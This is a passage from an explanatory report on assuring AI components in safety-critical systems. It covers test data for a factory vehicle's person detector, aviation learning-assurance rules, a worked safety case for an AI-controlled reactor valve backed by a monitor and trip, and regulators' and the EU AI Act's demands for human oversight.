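Covering the conditions takes a lot of data. If the factory has four kinds of lighting, five floor surfaces, six types of clothing and three ranges of distance, there are 360 combinations. Showing a miss rate below one in 100 would take 300 encounters without a miss for each combination, or 108,000 in all. Adding four ways in which a pallet might partly hide a person would raise the total to 432,000.

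The National Academies committee recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each. Training normally favours common cases, so a model can have good average accuracy but perform poorly in rare ones. The committee also wants a separate team to choose the test data.

That team should check whether the AI component relies on shortcuts. The committee describes a program that was supposed to distinguish bears from dogs but used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Changing the backgrounds of test pictures can expose this problem, so the factory could photograph the same workers in front of different walls and floors.

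None of this can cover conditions that nobody has thought of. There is also disagreement about how much a good development process proves. In conventional development, each stage finds mistakes left by the one before, so compliance with a standard is evidence about the product. Adelard thinks this reasoning is unlikely to work for many trained models, because developers cannot trace their intentions through to the model's behaviour.

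Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants more emphasis on the finished model and less on the development process. It expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input, then show that the deployed system meets them. Evidence from the finished model seems stronger, since a careful team can still produce a bad model, but only if the test data resemble real use.

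The FAA has agreed on the evidence needed for one small neural network. Collins Aerospace designed it to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and a failure would have only minor effects. The network was also an easier case than a pedestrian detector, because the company could presumably use the older algorithm to calculate the right answer for any test.

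### Aviation rules in October 2026

European and international bodies are still writing the rules for learning assurance. EASA has a regulatory proposal and a draft concept paper, and the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | AI at levels 1 and 2 | Published on 10 November 2025; still a proposal |
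| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules | Published on 3 June 2026; consultation closed on 12 August; not yet final |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Fixed models trained on labelled examples | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |

The joint standard is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* gives the later December date and lists a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

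The first edition of ED-324 will not cover the most critical functions. Aviation sets the software level by five grades of failure severity, from A for catastrophic failures down to E. ED-324 will go no higher than C, for failures with "major" effects. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for A or B, and EASA intends at first to reject trained components at those two levels.

This limit protects passengers only if engineers correctly rate how severe a failure of the function would be. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the severity that level C covers. A company that made a similar mistake about an AI function could follow ED-324 in full and still certify a function that could bring down an aircraft.

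Companies can already apply for approval of individual systems under special conditions, but few of these systems are in use. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) found no AI system with a medium level of automation active in aviation operations.

### A safety case for the cooling valve

The reactor's owner can combine evidence about the model, the monitor and the trip in a safety case. Suppose the main claim is that the model will cause the reactor to overheat with the feed running no more than once in 10,000 years. With invented figures, a short version might read:

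| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model lets the temperature reach 106.8°C no more than once a year | A year of trials in which it never did | One clean year supports only a limit of three times a year | Extend the trials to three years |
| 2. The monitor and second valve then fail no more than one time in 100 | 300 simulated demands without a failure; code review | Every simulation began at a normal feed rate | Repeat the tests at the highest feed rate |
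| 3. If they fail, the trip fails no more than one time in 100 | Maintenance records and yearly tests | The model might heat the vessel faster than a pump failure would | Recalculate how quickly the trip must act |
| 4. The monitor and the trip fail independently | Separate thermometers, valves and power supplies | A technician checks both thermometers against the same instrument | Use two instruments |
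| 5. The first four claims will stay true | Review of every change to the plant or model | The supplier might update the model overnight | Block remote updates |

If all five claims hold, the expected frequency is 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

One weak claim, such as the one about the thermometers, can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose one in ten of the monitor's failures came from a faulty calibration that also disabled the trip. As with the guided vehicle's lidar system, the chance of the trip failing when the monitor fails would then rise from 0.01 to about 0.11, and the reactor would overheat about once in 900 years.

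Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts "defeaters". In their method, called Assurance 2.0, a finished case must refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The supporting claims should together guarantee the claim above them, so that a reader who accepts all five rows cannot reasonably reject the conclusion. Their standard for finishing is demanding, because nobody should be able to think of new information that would change the judgment.

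They also ask how much each piece of evidence should change people's confidence. A monitor that fails one time in 100 has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 simulated demands, while one that fails one time in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance. A pass is therefore about 15 times as likely with the better monitor. A certificate showing that the team followed company procedure is much weaker evidence, because the team could probably have obtained it for either monitor.

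The test result also needs an argument that the simulator behaves like the plant before it can support claim 2. The engineers measured success in the simulator, but the owner wants to know about success in the plant. If the simulated vessel cools faster than the real valve can cool the real one, 300 passes are very weak evidence that the system will work there.

### Arguing toward a conclusion already chosen

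The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they may look only for evidence that supports approval. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and this confirmation bias as the main dangers in the method.

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, so the people responsible treated the case largely as paperwork.

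Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the solution is to include opposing arguments in the case. As well as listing defeaters, a company can commission a counter-case arguing for the opposite conclusion. For the reactor, a critic might argue that the plant is more dangerous with the model than without it. The model could mask a weakening pump by opening the cooling valve wider, and operators who no longer set the valve would get out of practice. The original case does not address this, because its main claim covers only overheating that the model causes.

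This reply is persuasive if the critic is free to do the job properly. A project team can easily write weak objections and refute them all. The owner could instead hire someone with no stake in the project, give that person access to the test data, and record which objections changed the design. A regulator should be suspicious of a long list of objections that changed nothing.

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the company and government safety frameworks they examined relied on weak assurance, such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers then corrected problems by adjusting the same model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They were more positive about "guaranteed safe" AI, a proposal to use a formal model of the world and a verifier to show that a system meets a precise safety specification. But they thought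 the proposal neglected hazard analysis and the checking of safety requirements, which are among the steps most likely to go wrong. For example, proving that the Mars Polar Lander met its specification would not have helped if the specification had still left out the unfolding legs.

### What nuclear and workplace regulators ask for

Britain's nuclear industry justifies safety software in two ways. The developer shows good practice at every stage, from the first specification to the installed system, and independent assessors then examine whether the result is fit for purpose. Adelard thinks AI weakens both kinds of evidence, because good practice for AI is still changing and assessors can do little with a trained model except test it from the outside.

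Adelard, a consultancy, therefore suggests basing the safety argument on the AI's role in the plant. The owner might show that the AI's failures do no harm, that other equipment or people prevent the harm, or that the AI removes more serious risks than it creates. Adelard recommends developing these methods for AI with limited control, such as over a single valve, before trying fully autonomous systems. Its recommendations are not the regulator's policy.

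Safe limits alone would not justify using AI. If a fixed stop keeps a valve within a harmless range, even a random number generator could control it safely. British owners must reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, so they would also have to show that the AI is a better choice than conventional equipment.

British workplace law applies much the same test to the factory. Bloomfield and Rushby trace HSE's published approach to tolerable risk to a public inquiry into nuclear safety. The main difference is when someone checks the evidence. A nuclear operator generally needs the regulator's agreement before making an important change, whereas a factory owner must assess the risks of the guided vehicle but can normally start using it without HSE's approval, and an inspector may not read the assessment until after an accident.

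The American rule for hazardous chemicals requires owners to analyze hazards and review changes, but not to produce a safety case. An owner could therefore comply without writing down why the model, monitor and trip are safe together.

### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duty covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skill, training and authority.

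The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Aviation follows a separate route. As Stroeve and colleagues explain, the Act amended EU aviation law so that the high-risk requirements must be taken into account, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response.

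The duty does not specify how quickly a person must be able to act. The guided vehicle's owner could train a remote operator and give her a working stop button, yet she would still be half a second too late to save a person 3 metres ahead. A regulator could object that this oversight is ineffective. The owner could answer better if the safety case stated the operator's measured reaction times and relied on the scanner for hazards that need a faster response.
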